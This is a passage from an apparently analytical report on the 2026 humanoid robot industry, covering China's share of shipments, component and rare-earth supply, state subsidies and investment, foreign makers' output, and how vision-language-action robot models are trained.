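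Chip supply is a concern for Chinese makers even without new export controls. AgiBot's supply-chain chief, Zhan Kun, called the supply of chips and other core materials a major challenge, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. AgiBot is looking for several sources and developing some critical parts itself. Unitree reported that world memory chip prices rose sharply after the end of 2025, and warned that export controls could disrupt its imports.

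Precision mechanical parts are the other weakness. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to MERICS. Planetary roller screws, which carry heavier loads in linear actuators, also come from only a few specialists. China makes strain-wave reducers, but only two Chinese companies had begun mass-producing them for humanoids by the end of 2025, according to a listing document that one of them filed in Hong Kong. Leaderdrive's reducers are cheap, but many engineers still consider Harmonic Drive's more reliable.

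Unitree needs fewer of these parts because it uses planetary reducers. Makers of full-size factory robots, which need more strength and precision, may therefore have a lower domestic share than Unitree's 80%. Chinese suppliers are trying to close the gap with new designs and materials, according to Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids*.

China's share of world production capacity also varies by part. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* puts it at 90% for motor magnets, 40% for precision bearings and encoders, and 30% for driver boards and power electronics. With 40% of the world's capacity for bearings and encoders, China could supply all its own humanoid makers, since they need so few. Foreign makers could also buy those parts elsewhere, but only 10% of magnet capacity is outside China.

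### Rare-earth magnets

A stronger magnet gives a motor more torque for the same size and weight, so robot makers want magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, the strongest type in common use. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of metals that are difficult to separate from their ores and from each other.

China has about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of its refining and magnet processing, according to McKinsey. Most ore from new mines elsewhere would therefore still need processing in China. Japan and the United States each have only about 3% of magnet capacity.

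Chinese exporters need government licences for some rare-earth materials and magnets. Licensing lets the government delay shipments, choose which customers receive them and ask how the materials will be used, without announcing a ban. McKinsey reports that changes to the licensing rules have made supply volatile, and Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages affected production of Optimus. Wccftech reports that Morgan Stanley believes China could use its control of rare earths to raise or lower Western manufacturers' output.

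The main problem for humanoid makers outside China at present is getting magnets in the right sizes and grades on time. Quantity matters less, because they ship so few robots that they need very few magnets compared with carmakers. A missing magnet can delay a robot worth tens of thousands of dollars, even though the magnet accounts for little of the cost.

China imposed further export curbs and sanctions on selected US organisations after the US robot rule of July 2026, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree prices Shanghai IPO at about $9 billion valuation*. Using magnets as leverage is risky for China too, because it makes foreign makers and governments more willing to pay for alternative suppliers, and the United States could respond by restricting the computing modules that Chinese robots need.

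### How AgiBot increased production

AgiBot took more than two years to build its first 5,000 robots, then about six months to reach 15,000. Zhan credited the faster pace largely to new suppliers with experience in large-scale manufacturing. About 60% of the suppliers that AgiBot added in 2025 were listed companies or came from the car industry, and the proportion rose further in early 2026.

AgiBot's output jumped around the start of 2026 rather than rising steadily. It averaged about 330 robots a month in 2025, according to TrendForce. Since the start of 2026, each further 5,000 robots has taken about three months, a steady rate of close to 1,700 a month.

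A steady rate could mean that AgiBot had reached the limit of its production lines or that it was matching output to orders. Zhan sees a shortage of paying uses as the main constraint, which supports the second explanation.

### The experience curve

The experience curve is a rule of thumb for how costs fall as makers gain practice. Each time total output since the first unit doubles, the cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage:

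C(n) = C(1) × (1 − r)^(log₂ n)

C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and r, the learning rate, is the fraction by which cost falls each time n doubles. The exponent, log₂ n, is the number of doublings. If r is 20%, a part that first cost $100 costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $51 after three.

Unitree, which sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025 according to China Daily, is a real but rough example. The next table combines this total with figures from the prospectus, the margins that 郑 reported and the 2023 price from eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. The cost column is the price minus the gross margin.

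| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price, yuan | Gross margin | Average cost, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,000 | 87.7% | 73,000 |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,000 | 69.3% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,000 | 63.2% | 61,000 |

From the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, total sales rose from 417 to 5,632, or about 3.75 doublings. The average price fell to 64% of its earlier level, which gives a learning rate of 1 − 0.64^(1/3.75), or about 11% per doubling. Average cost fell to 77%, which gives a learning rate of 7%.

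Much of the fall in Unitree's humanoid prices came from lower margins rather than lower costs. Between 2023 and 2025, the average price fell by 427,000 yuan and the average cost by only 12,000. The improvement in margins that eWeek notes was for the company as a whole. Unitree's margin on humanoids fell, while its margin on robot dogs rose from 43.7% to 56.7%.

Even the 7% partly reflects Unitree's shift in sales from the H1 to the smaller G1, which costs less to build regardless of experience. But Unitree had already learned a great deal from robot dogs, which use similar joints. It sold 33,294 robot dogs in the same three years. With a dozen actuators each, they contained about 400,000, compared with about 140,000 in its humanoids if each has 25. Counting actuators instead of humanoids would give fewer doublings and a higher learning rate.

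If the price falls 11% each time total production doubles, halving it would take about six more doublings, to a total of more than 300,000 robots. If the cost falls 7% per doubling, halving it would take almost ten doublings, to a total of several million robots. A simpler design or a cheaper material could bring the cost down much sooner.

Full-size robots are the furthest from a price at which they would pay for themselves. Guotai Securities, cited by MERICS, calculates that a humanoid is worth buying at 160,000 yuan, because it would recover that price in two years by replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. This assumes that one robot does a full worker's job, and the price would have to be lower if it does less. Industrial humanoids in China cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. *Nine out of Every Ten Humanoid Robots Worldwide* (Sun, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley survey in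 which 92% of Chinese companies would adopt humanoids on a large scale only if they cost less than 200,000 yuan.

Component prices have fallen faster than Unitree's costs. Global Times reports that some robot hands cost 20,000 to 50,000 yuan in 2025 and some models now cost around 10,000. It also claims that the price of a joint motor fell from 50,000–60,000 yuan in 2018 to 500–600 yuan now. Even if costs fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a 99% fall would take about 21 doublings, or a more than millionfold increase, so the newspaper is probably comparing a specialist motor from 2018 with a simpler, mass-produced one.

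### Chinese parts in foreign robots

SAG's 97% is a share of finished robots, so it excludes the Chinese parts used in the other 3%. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that most American robotics start-ups already work with Chinese suppliers. Sunday Robotics, Dyna and XDOF run their hardware teams from China, and Tesla buys Chinese parts for Optimus. Global Times reports that a subsidiary of Avonflow, a Chinese maker of heated towel rails, has agreed to supply structural parts for the joints of a leading North American company's next humanoid.

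Chinese experts argued in May 2025 that Tesla could not meet its target of making Optimus robots for $20,000 each without China, according to OODA Loop's *Tesla can’t make Optimus robot for US$20,000 without China*. Morgan Stanley's cost comparison supports their argument. Sun reports that 56 of the 100 companies the bank considers most important to the industry are Chinese, and MERICS puts China's share of key component companies at 63%. Both figures count companies, so they don't measure how much of each robot's value comes from China.

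Joints are still a small business for Huayan Robotics, which makes complete joint modules and supplies humanoid makers in China and abroad. Its revenue from motors, joints and similar parts fell 19% to 40.3 million yuan ($6 million) in the first half of 2026, partly because customers were still ordering humanoid parts in small batches. Its total sales in the Americas, including industrial robots, were 4.5 million yuan.

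China's 97% share of shipments counts robots by maker, so it understates how much foreign companies depend on China. It doesn't understate China's share of the value of all parts, because the foreign parts in Chinese robots are worth more in total than the Chinese parts in foreign ones. Suppose that all robots cost the same, and that Chinese parts make up 80% of the value of each Chinese robot and half the value of each foreign one. China's share of parts would then be 0.97 × 80% + 0.03 × 50%, or about 79%.

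The Texas company Apptronik may show how much it costs to depend less on China. It is designing its Apollo humanoid around available suppliers and production in Texas and Mexico, and aims to keep the cost of parts under $50,000, according to Sacra's *Tesla Manufacturing Advantage for Optimus*. That is close to Morgan Stanley's figure for a robot with Chinese parts. If Apptronik reaches its target mostly with North American parts, the $130,000 estimate for a robot without Chinese parts will look far too high. However, some of its suppliers may buy magnets, motors or bearings from China.

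## State support and investment

Chinese public bodies support humanoid makers from early research to export. The central government mainly sets priorities and leaves much of the spending to cities, districts and state-owned companies. No published total exists for the cost of this support. The table gives an example of each kind.

| Kind of support | Example | Date | Published sum |
|---|---|---|---|
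| National plan | Industry ministry's guidance on humanoids | 2023 | None |
| State investment fund | National Venture Capital Guidance Fund and three regional funds | December 2025 | 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, for all emerging technologies |
| District subsidy | Minhang, Shanghai | March 2026 to March 2029 | Up to 30 million yuan per parts project |
| Consumer subsidy | Jiangsu province | Until end of December 2026 | 15% of the price, up to 1,500 yuan |
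| Public purchasing | State-owned companies' orders | 2025 | Part of more than 2 billion yuan |
| Data collection | Centre in Wuhan | Open in November 2026 | None |
| Export insurance | Policy for AgiBot | June 2026 | None |
| Customs codes | Code for "intelligent bionic robots" | January 2026 | None |

### From national plans to local subsidies

In 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) called for faster technical breakthroughs, trials and large-scale use of humanoids. World Journal's *機器人不能只會跳舞 中國官方下指標* (2026) describes an official timetable of prototypes and small pilots until 2025, followed by batch deployment in 2026. By 2027, China is to control its own supply chain and rank among the world's top competitors.

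"Embodied intelligence", the Chinese policy term for AI in machines that act in the physical world, entered the government's annual work report in 2025. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 lists it among the industries of the future and calls for ways to fund them and share their risks, according to Xinhua.

Such plans provide no direct funding, but local officials design their own schemes to match them. Beijing has made humanoid robots a priority industry for the same five years and already has more than 30 makers, according to China Daily's *Beijing targets humanoid robots as priority industry*. Shanghai adopted a city plan in 2025, and its Minhang district then drew up subsidies to carry it out.

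The Minhang District Economic Commission (2026) covers up to 30% of a company's research costs for core parts that have reached the market, such as joints, sensors and chips. The maximum is 30 million yuan ($4.4 million), which would require a company to spend 100 million yuan on one project, more than Unitree's average yearly research budget from 2023 to 2025. Minhang also pays up to 30% of the cost of computing power, half the interest on a loan for one year, and the full fee for a loan guarantee.

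Buyers can also claim money. Minhang refunds companies 30% of the price of a new robot product, up to 3 million yuan per buyer, if they buy it from an unrelated developer, adapt it and put it to use. The refund would reduce the price of a typical Chinese industrial humanoid from 300,000–500,000 yuan to 210,000–350,000 yuan. That is still well above the 160,000-yuan break-even price that MERICS cites, so a company that buys one in Minhang probably has a reason other than saving money, such as wanting to learn how to use it.

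Jiangsu's scheme favours much cheaper machines. The province extended its consumer subsidy to humanoids and robot dogs around the end of August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Robotics Pioneers Pivot to Embodied AI as First-Half Revenues Surge* (2026). The subsidy is 15% of the price, up to 1,500 yuan, so a small educational robot gets the full 15% discount, but a PrimeBOT gets 7.5% and a Unitree G1 only 1.5%. The extension came too late to affect first-half shipments.

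### Funds, data centres and exports

MERICS reports that the national venture fund and its regional funds will invest 1 trillion yuan ($147 billion) over 20 years in robotics and other emerging technologies. The share for robot makers is unknown. Spread evenly, the total would be 25 billion yuan every six months across all the technologies.

Local governments also create customers for robots. They pay for many of the data-collection centres described earlier, and some set up joint ventures with robot makers. An unnamed source close to investors told Reuters that local governments could provide 80 to 90% of the initial investment in such ventures.

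Suppose a city puts 90 million yuan into a joint venture and a robot maker puts in 10 million. If the venture then spends 40 million on the maker's robots, the maker books sales worth four times its own investment without finding an independent customer. Unless the maker's accounts identify the buyer, these sales look the same as sales to a factory that chose the robots for the work they can do.

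The Wuhan centre has over 3,000 square metres of mock factories, shops, offices and homes, according to Global Times' *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). Its 40 trainers produce more than 20,000 usable recordings a day, or about 500 each. That is roughly one a minute over an eight-hour day, so the recordings must be of short actions rather than whole jobs.

Support for exports has been more modest. In June the state insurer China Export & Credit Insurance Corporation issued a policy covering overseas risks on an AgiBot export project. Such insurance typically pays the exporter if a foreign buyer defaults or political events block payment, which makes selling on credit safer. AgiBot's co-president, Jiang Qingsong, told Global Times that the company wants more than 30% of its 2026 sales to come from abroad, and possibly more than half later.

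The new customs code is supposed to speed up export clearance. It costs the state almost nothing and lets officials count the exports separately. China's statisticians classified robot manufacturing as a separate industry in 2017, and analysts quoted by Global Times say this made later policy support easier.

### Training robots in real workplaces

On 9 June 2026, MIIT and the commission that oversees central state-owned companies announced a national programme to train humanoids and robot dogs in real workplaces. 凤凰网科技's *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026) reproduces the full notice. A training site can be as small as one workstation. Ten provinces and cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, must each choose at least 20 sites, and each participating company must choose at least ten.

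At each site, the employer forms a consortium with a robot maker or service company, suppliers and researchers. The members sign an agreement that sets performance targets and divides the inventions and proceeds. The employer provides access to the workstation, alters it as little as possible and supplies data about the work. The robot company trains its machines there. The employer or an outside tester then measures the robots' success rate, time savings and safety, and assesses whether they make economic sense. If the robots pass, local governments and state companies are expected to install them at similar sites.

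The official planning form contains a worked example from a battery factory, where a humanoid plugs high-voltage test connectors into battery packs. It has to place each connector to within half a millimetre, finish in 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. Even a robot that just met this demanding standard would fail two or three times an hour. UBTECH's founder has described humanoids in Chinese factories as only half as efficient as people, according to MERICS. Many may therefore be uneconomic even if they can do the task.

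In the programme's Chinese notice, the ministries aim to help build the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand, and robot dogs appear to count as well as humanoids. They don't promise that 10,000 robots will be at work by December. News reports made the target sound firmer. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) reports a target of more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of the year, and Tang's *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also describes a commercial rollout of 10,000.

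The planning form's example, which has ten robots at one site, also suggests that 10,000 would be hard to reach. If every region chose the minimum of 20 sites and put ten robots at each, the regions would use 2,000 in total. The other 8,000 would need another 800 sites, or 80 state-owned companies with ten sites each.

The notice contains no central budget. The ministries ask provinces to support the work with special funds and prizes, and promise that later policies and projects will favour regions and companies that do well. They also encourage "humanoid robots as a service", in which customers lease robots or pay by results instead of buying them. This would lower the risk for employers, but the maker or a leasing company would own machines that may not earn enough to cover their cost.

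Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute at a state research academy, expects the programme to bring in orders quickly, according to Guo's *两部门启动实景实训行动 人形机器人产业规模化应用加速落地* (2026). The programme also aims to reduce waste. Earlier training grounds had many different backers and often copied one another's scenarios, according to Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* (2026). In *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* (2026), the policy consultancy China Policy considers the site quotas and the duty to copy successful projects strong enough to make the programme a state-led effort to scale up the industry, rather than another round of demonstrations.

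The ministries announced the programme three weeks before the half-year ended, and site plans were not due until 30 June, so the programme cannot explain the 97% figure. It could matter more for the second half. Counterpoint forecasts just over 50,000 humanoids for 2026, which leaves about 28,000 for July to December. An extra 10,000 would be more than a third of that. Participants had to report their results by 30 November.

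### Private money and the Hong Kong queue

Investors put 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) into the sector across 322 deals in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese deal database ITjuzi, cited by Reuters. The average deal was about 290 million yuan ($43 million), nearly ten times the largest research subsidy in Minhang. The total is about 19 times what IDC estimates the world's humanoid makers earned in the same six months, although some of the money probably went to companies that make other robots, parts or software.

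Reuters reports that Beijing's promotion of the industry has drawn in money from local governments as well as private investors, and deal totals do not separate the two. Leo Wang of the venture firm Qianchuang Capital called the boom "campaign-style innovation", a Chinese phrase for a rush of companies and capital into a field that the state favours. Wang described founders who attracted dozens of potential investors within weeks and refused ordinary checks on their businesses. By September, some companies' valuations had fallen by 30 to 50%.

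Many of these investors hope to recoup their money when the companies go public. At least 46 robotics-related companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong in June, more than a tenth of all applicants, according to The Straits Times' *China robotics firms line up IPOs to pitch next phase of AI* (2026). They included Leju and Deep Robotics, but "robotics-related" covers far more than humanoid makers. Reuters counted at least half a dozen humanoid companies preparing to list in Hong Kong or on the mainland.

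The Chinese state also influences Hong Kong listings, since mainland companies typically need approval from mainland regulators, according to Mint's *Chinese Regulators Seek Higher Bar for Humanoid-Robotics Listings*. The slowdown that regulators began in September could make venture investors wait longer for their money and leave them less willing to fund the next company. Applications have continued, however, and Noetix, which makes low-cost humanoids, filed confidentially in Hong Kong in October, according to TechNode's *Affordable humanoid robot maker Noetix reportedly files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

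### How much of the lead the state explains

Barclays analysts attribute China's lead in robotics to a "decade-long, state-guided push", and Chan lists "massive state support" among the advantages of Chinese start-ups. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing technology research institute, told Global Times that the manufacturing base, early institutional frameworks and wide range of uses mattered more than "mere policy slogans". These views overlap, because the early frameworks Zhang praises, such as the industry classification, were also government policy.

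Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the number of robots China shipped with its share of all shipments. On SAG's figures, Chinese makers shipped about 18,500 robots and all others fewer than 570. If 13,000 of the Chinese robots would not have existed without public money, China's share would still have been about 90% without them. State support could therefore explain most of the volume but very little of the share. This calculation assumes that the remaining Chinese robots would have cost the same, but they might have been more expensive without the manufacturing experience and parts orders that the other 13,000 provided.

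Most of China's 140 or more humanoid makers hardly affect its 97% share of shipments. AgiBot and Unitree shipped about 14,300 robots between them, and China's share would have been 96% if they had been the only Chinese makers. The number of companies is often cited as a sign of subsidy, and so many companies with so few sales do suggest that money, whether public or private, has been easy to get.

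Unitree's profits are the best evidence on the other side. *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026) reports that the company lost 11 million yuan in 2023, then made profits of 95 million in 2024 and 278 million in 2025. Its adjusted profit for 2025, which excludes most one-off government grants under Chinese accounting rules, was even higher. Less than 10% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from industrial customers such as factories and power grids, Mint reports, so state companies' purchases of robots for such work cannot have driven its growth.

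Unitree may have needed state support even though it is profitable. Adjusted profit can include tax breaks and regular grants, and subsidies may have made suppliers' parts cheaper, which the profit figure would not show. Unitree also sells to universities, which in China mostly run on public money. Its profits are weak evidence about AgiBot, which has not published a profit, or UBTECH, which makes a loss.

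Exports are harder to attribute to public buyers, because Chinese cities did not order the robots sold abroad. By the estimates given earlier, Chinese makers sold roughly 2,300 to 4,300 humanoids abroad in the half-year, several times what all foreign makers shipped. Subsidies for research and parts may have lowered the prices of these robots, but the usual advantages of Chinese supply chains would also have lowered them.

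Makers could settle much of this by reporting grants and tax relief separately and by breaking down their sales into those to state bodies, to ventures they partly own and to independent customers. Researchers could also compare companies in Minhang with similar ones in districts without such subsidies, before and after March 2026, though districts that already have strong robot companies may be more likely to offer subsidies. Sales in Jiangsu after its discount expires will be a smaller test. If they fall only briefly, the discount mostly brought purchases forward.

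Supporters and critics of the policy both point to electric cars. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has said that robotics is where electric vehicles were a decade ago, and Morgan Stanley makes the same comparison. MERICS notes that many state-supported Chinese carmakers first learned to build cheap vehicles and became technically capable later. China ended its national purchase subsidy for electric cars after 2022, though it kept a tax exemption, and sales kept growing. An industry can therefore outlast a subsidy that helped create it, but this example doesn't show how large the industry would have become without the subsidy, or how much money went to companies that failed.

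The solar industry is a less encouraging precedent. Chinese companies used extensive local support to dominate world production, then built so much capacity that prices collapsed and several of the largest makers lost money in 2024. According to MERICS, a representative of China's main planning agency has acknowledged that an overcrowded humanoid market could also lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research. Buyers already had uses for cars and electricity, but most employers have yet to find a job that a humanoid does well enough to pay for.

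## Makers outside China and the contest over robot software

Makers outside China shipped fewer than 570 humanoids in the first half of 2026, by SAG's figures, but they built more than that. Figure AI of California alone had a fleet of about 740 robots by the second quarter, according to a chart from its chief executive cited in News.ru's *В американском стартапе роботов стало больше, чем сотрудников-людей*. IDC credited Figure with shipping only dozens in the half-year, so most of its robots evidently stayed with the company.

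| Maker | Robots built | Robots with customers | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Not published | None reported | Outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |
| Figure AI | About 740 in its fleet | Dozens shipped in the first half of 2026 | Capacity for 12,000 a year |
| Agility Robotics | About 10 of the new Digit 5, plus older Digits | A handful at each customer | About 800 Digit 5s at work in 2027 |
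| 1X | Not published | None reported | First customer shipments by the end of 2026 |
| Apptronik | Not published | Trials only | First robots at GXO in late 2027 |
| Boston Dynamics | Not published; pilot line for up to 1,000 | Some training at owner Hyundai's US site | Factory work from 2028 |

### Tesla and Figure

Tesla began making Optimus on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, in October 2026. It called these its first production-quality robots but gave no unit count or price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants the line to reach 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. That weekly output would exceed SAG's worldwide count for six months.

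Tesla has fallen behind an earlier plan for its Optimus robots. At the start of the year, it intended to have thousands working in its own factories and at its first partners' sites by the end of 2026, according to Yeniçağ's *20 bin dolarlık gelecek*. Instead, the first robots from Fremont are going into a training programme. Musk told investors that the hands, the durability of some components and the AI for open-ended tasks need more work, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*.

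Figure is further along in production. By about the start of May it had built more than 350 Figure 03 robots and had gone from building one a day to one an hour in four months, according to DonanımHaber's *Figure AI, saat başı 1 insansı robot üretmeye başladı*. It planned to build 55 that week. At that rate it would build about 2,900 in a year, a quarter of the 12,000 it is aiming for. Even building one an hour around the clock would yield only 8,760, so Figure needs a faster line as well as longer shifts.

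### Agility's accounts

Oregon-based Agility Robotics offers the clearest view of an American humanoid business because it has published its accounts. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 5 November 2026 by merging with a company set up for that purpose. In 2025 it had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million, according to Crowe's *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it took in $174,362 and sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

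Agility sold no robots, but it may still have shipped some. It rents some of its robots to customers and keeps ownership of them, so those deliveries don't count as sales.

Agility's accounts suggest that one published estimate of its shipments is too high. According to CGTN, Omdia estimated that Figure, Agility and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 robots in 2025. Agility's robot sales that year were about $1.55 million. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, found that five of the robots were priced at $210,000 each, and at that price the company would have sold about seven. Sankar also estimates that Agility moved roughly $10 million worth of robots from stock into its rental fleet. If each cost at least $150,000 to build, that is at most 67 robots. Agility therefore probably shipped no more than 75 robots in 2025, half of Omdia's minimum.

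Agility's fleets at individual customers are small. The logistics company GXO has three Digit robots at its main site. The car-parts maker Schaeffler says it has three in its US plants, while Agility says it has eight.

Agility has many more robots on order than in its fleet. It reports more than $300 million in orders, all from one customer's three-year rental contract for 1,000 Digit 5s. The total depends on Agility meeting certain milestones, according to GeekWire. The customer is a related party and will receive rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service. The order is therefore weaker evidence of demand than a full-price purchase by an independent company would be.

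Agility had built about ten Digit 5s by November. It projects that about 800 will be at work in 2027, although it doesn't plan to make the model generally available until the end of that year. Its factory was designed to build up to 10,000 robots a year, so floor space isn't limiting production.

### 1X, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics

1X, a company founded in Norway and now based in California, makes a home robot called Neo. It opened a factory in Hayward in April 2026 with capacity for 10,000 robots a year. Advance orders for the $20,000 robot took up the first year's production within five days of its launch in October 2025, according to 1X (2026), but no customer had yet received one. The first machines off the line went to the company's laboratory and its own home tests. 1X promised to ship to customers by the end of 2026.

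Apptronik has tested its Apollo robot on more than 50 logistics tasks with GXO. In November the two companies signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 Apollos over four years, according to Nexithon Technologies. A letter of intent usually does not oblige the buyer to purchase. GXO also has rental agreements with Agility and Reflex Robotics, so it has not committed to one design.

Boston Dynamics has the most concrete plan for large-scale factory use, and its main customer is its majority owner, Hyundai. Hyundai holds 88% of the company, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. In January 2026, Boston Dynamics had a pilot line that could build up to 1,000 full-size Atlas robots, and its chief executive expected sales to outside customers by around 2028, according to Chea (2026), in *Boston Dynamics opens pilot line for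 up to 1,000 Atlas robots*.

The company met its first deadline. It had promised a fleet of Atlas robots in 2026 for Hyundai's new training centre in Georgia, which began trial operations in June and was fully open by September, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*. Hyundai's targets for later years have become less ambitious. In January, it spoke of tens of thousands of robots in its group's plants by 2028. It now plans to start in 2028 with robots that put parts in order for the assembly line, and to place about 25,000 in Hyundai and Kia factories "over the next few years". Assembly work is due to follow by 2030, according to 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026).

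### Robots that companies keep

When Tesla moves an Optimus from its production line to its own training site, the robot stays within the company, so trackers have no shipment to count. Companies also rarely report such transfers.

A shipment tracker could count an Atlas that Boston Dynamics delivers to Hyundai, since the two are separate companies, or exclude it as a transfer within one group. The choice will matter once Hyundai takes thousands of the robots, because the planned 25,000 is about as many humanoids as IDC counted worldwide in the first half of 2026.

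Leaving out robots that makers kept in-house could have had only a limited effect on the 97% figure so far. As calculated earlier, counting another 1,500 foreign robots would have lowered China's share to 90%. Figure's fleet passed 100 robots at the end of 2025 and reached 740 in the second quarter, so it added at most about 640. To reach 1,500, other foreign makers would have had to keep almost 900 more. Chinese companies also keep robots for their own factories and data collection, and counting those would push China's share back up.

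### Why foreign makers shipped so few

None of the six companies sells a child-sized research robot, the type that accounted for much of Unitree's volume. Agility charges about $200,000 for a Digit. Unitree's cheapest humanoid costs about $6,000 and a small AgiBot model about $14,000, according to Ngo (2026) in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*.

The two kinds of robot also need to do different things before anyone will buy them. Researchers want a body they can program, show organisers want a routine that works every time, and warehouse operators want a robot that does a job without supervision. American makers mostly chose the warehouse market, and the software for it is unfinished.

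Agility rents out its Digit robot for $8,500 a month. Sankar calculates that at this price Digit must run for about 330 hours a month, or two shifts, to cost about as much per hour as an American warehouse worker. On a single shift it costs around $49 an hour, roughly double. These figures assume the robot works as fast as a person. At half that speed it would have to run for 660 of the month's 730 hours to match the worker's cost, leaving little time for charging and repairs. GXO's chief executive has said the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects to wait a couple of years for one.

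Renting also slows growth because the maker has to pay for each robot long before the customer does. The parts for one Digit cost about $150,000, so the maker has to spend $150 million upfront on parts for a fleet of 1,000. Sankar estimates that each robot takes about 21 months to earn back the cost of its parts. Unitree gets its money at or near delivery and can spend it on the next batch.

A thinner supply chain adds to the cost. Infobae reports that Tesla called Optimus the hardest product it has ever had to scale up because no dedicated supply chain for humanoids existed. In September, Tesla approved three Chinese companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, as mass-production suppliers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. 1X instead makes its own motors, batteries and sensors.

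Agility is counting on higher production to cut the cost of parts, which it expects to fall to $75,000 per robot when it builds 1,000 robots a year and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. That is a 24% fall for each doubling of annual output, whereas Unitree's average cost fell by only about 7% with each doubling of its total output. The two rates are not strictly comparable, but Agility's looks optimistic.

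Weak demand explains the low shipments of makers outside China better than lack of money does. Humanoid start-ups in the United States and Japan are struggling to find industrial buyers, according to Chan. Lack of money explains little, since Agility's merger valued it at $2.5 billion and Tesla expected to invest more than $25 billion in 2026 across all its businesses. Chinese makers also find the industrial market difficult. UBTECH shipped 921 full-size robots in the half-year, only about a tenth of AgiBot's volume. That was still far more than any American company shipped, but UBTECH's lead over them was much smaller than the lead of all Chinese makers over everyone else.

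### How a vision-language-action model works

Shipment figures measure manufacturing and sales, so they leave out some of the leading software developers. The American companies Physical Intelligence, Skild AI and Generalist build AI models to control robots but do not sell humanoids.

Most of these systems are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA receives camera images, a written or spoken instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and the current angles of the robot's joints. It cuts each image into small patches and turns the patches and words into lists of numbers. A large neural network then works out how they relate, for example which patches show the cup. Developers usually start from a network already trained on images and text from the internet, so the robot can recognise many objects missing from its own training recordings.

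The final part of the model produces movements, usually by planning a short sequence of target positions for every joint that lasts perhaps one second. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, takes new pictures and plans again. Faster control software keeps the joints on target and, in a walking robot, maintains balance.

Developers train the movement part on recordings of people guiding robots. One common method, flow matching, adds random noise to a recorded movement and trains the network to find the way back:

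xₜ = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

error = ‖v(xₜ, t, o) − (a − ε)‖²

Here a is the recorded movement, ε is random noise, and t, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture of the two. The observation o contains the images, instruction and joint angles. The network's output, v, is its estimate of the direction from the noise to the recorded movement, and training reduces the error in that estimate. After training, the model starts from pure noise and takes a few small steps in the direction it predicts to reach a usable movement. It can therefore produce one of several good ways to grasp a cup, whereas a model that averaged the examples might reach between two good grasps and miss the cup.

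Small errors add up over a long job. If a robot completes each step 95% of the time, it completes a ten-step job only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) unless it can recover from mistakes. Recovery is hard to learn from demonstrations by skilled human operators, because they rarely make mistakes.

Some developers now combine VLAs with world models, which predict the results of an action. Counterpoint considers this the field's new direction because such systems can adapt to a task with few or no examples, according to 凤凰网's *2026上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300% 前五均为中国厂商* (2026).

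### Why training data is scarce

Language models learned from text that people had already written. Nobody had a similar store of robot movements, so companies have had to record them, and an operator guiding one robot for an hour produces at most an hour of data.

Toyota's experimental wheeled robot, ELEY, learned to fold T-shirts after about 1,500 repetitions over two weeks, according to Минфин's *400 тысяч роботов на заводах Toyota* (2026). Boston Dynamics staff guide Atlas with virtual-reality headsets or wear suits that record their movements.

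Simulation helps with some skills more than others. Figure trained the latest version of its walking software entirely in simulation, on random terrain, and its robots could then climb real stairs without further adjustment, according to DonanımHaber. A foot on a hard step is fairly easy to simulate. The way cloth, cables and slippery packaging bend and slide is much harder to simulate, so training robots to handle them depends more on real recordings.

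### What the published tests show

Developers mostly test their models on their own robots and tasks, which makes success rates from different papers hard to compare. The results still show which kinds of data helped.

In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence tested whether a robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. The training data included only about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots with arms, made in roughly a hundred homes. Most of the data came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the internet. The model did roughly as well as a version that had also been trained in the test homes, so the variety of places in the training data seems to have mattered a great deal.

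The company's later model, *π\*0.6* (2025), learned from demonstrations and from its own attempts, during which people stepped in to correct its mistakes. This training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and assembling boxes.

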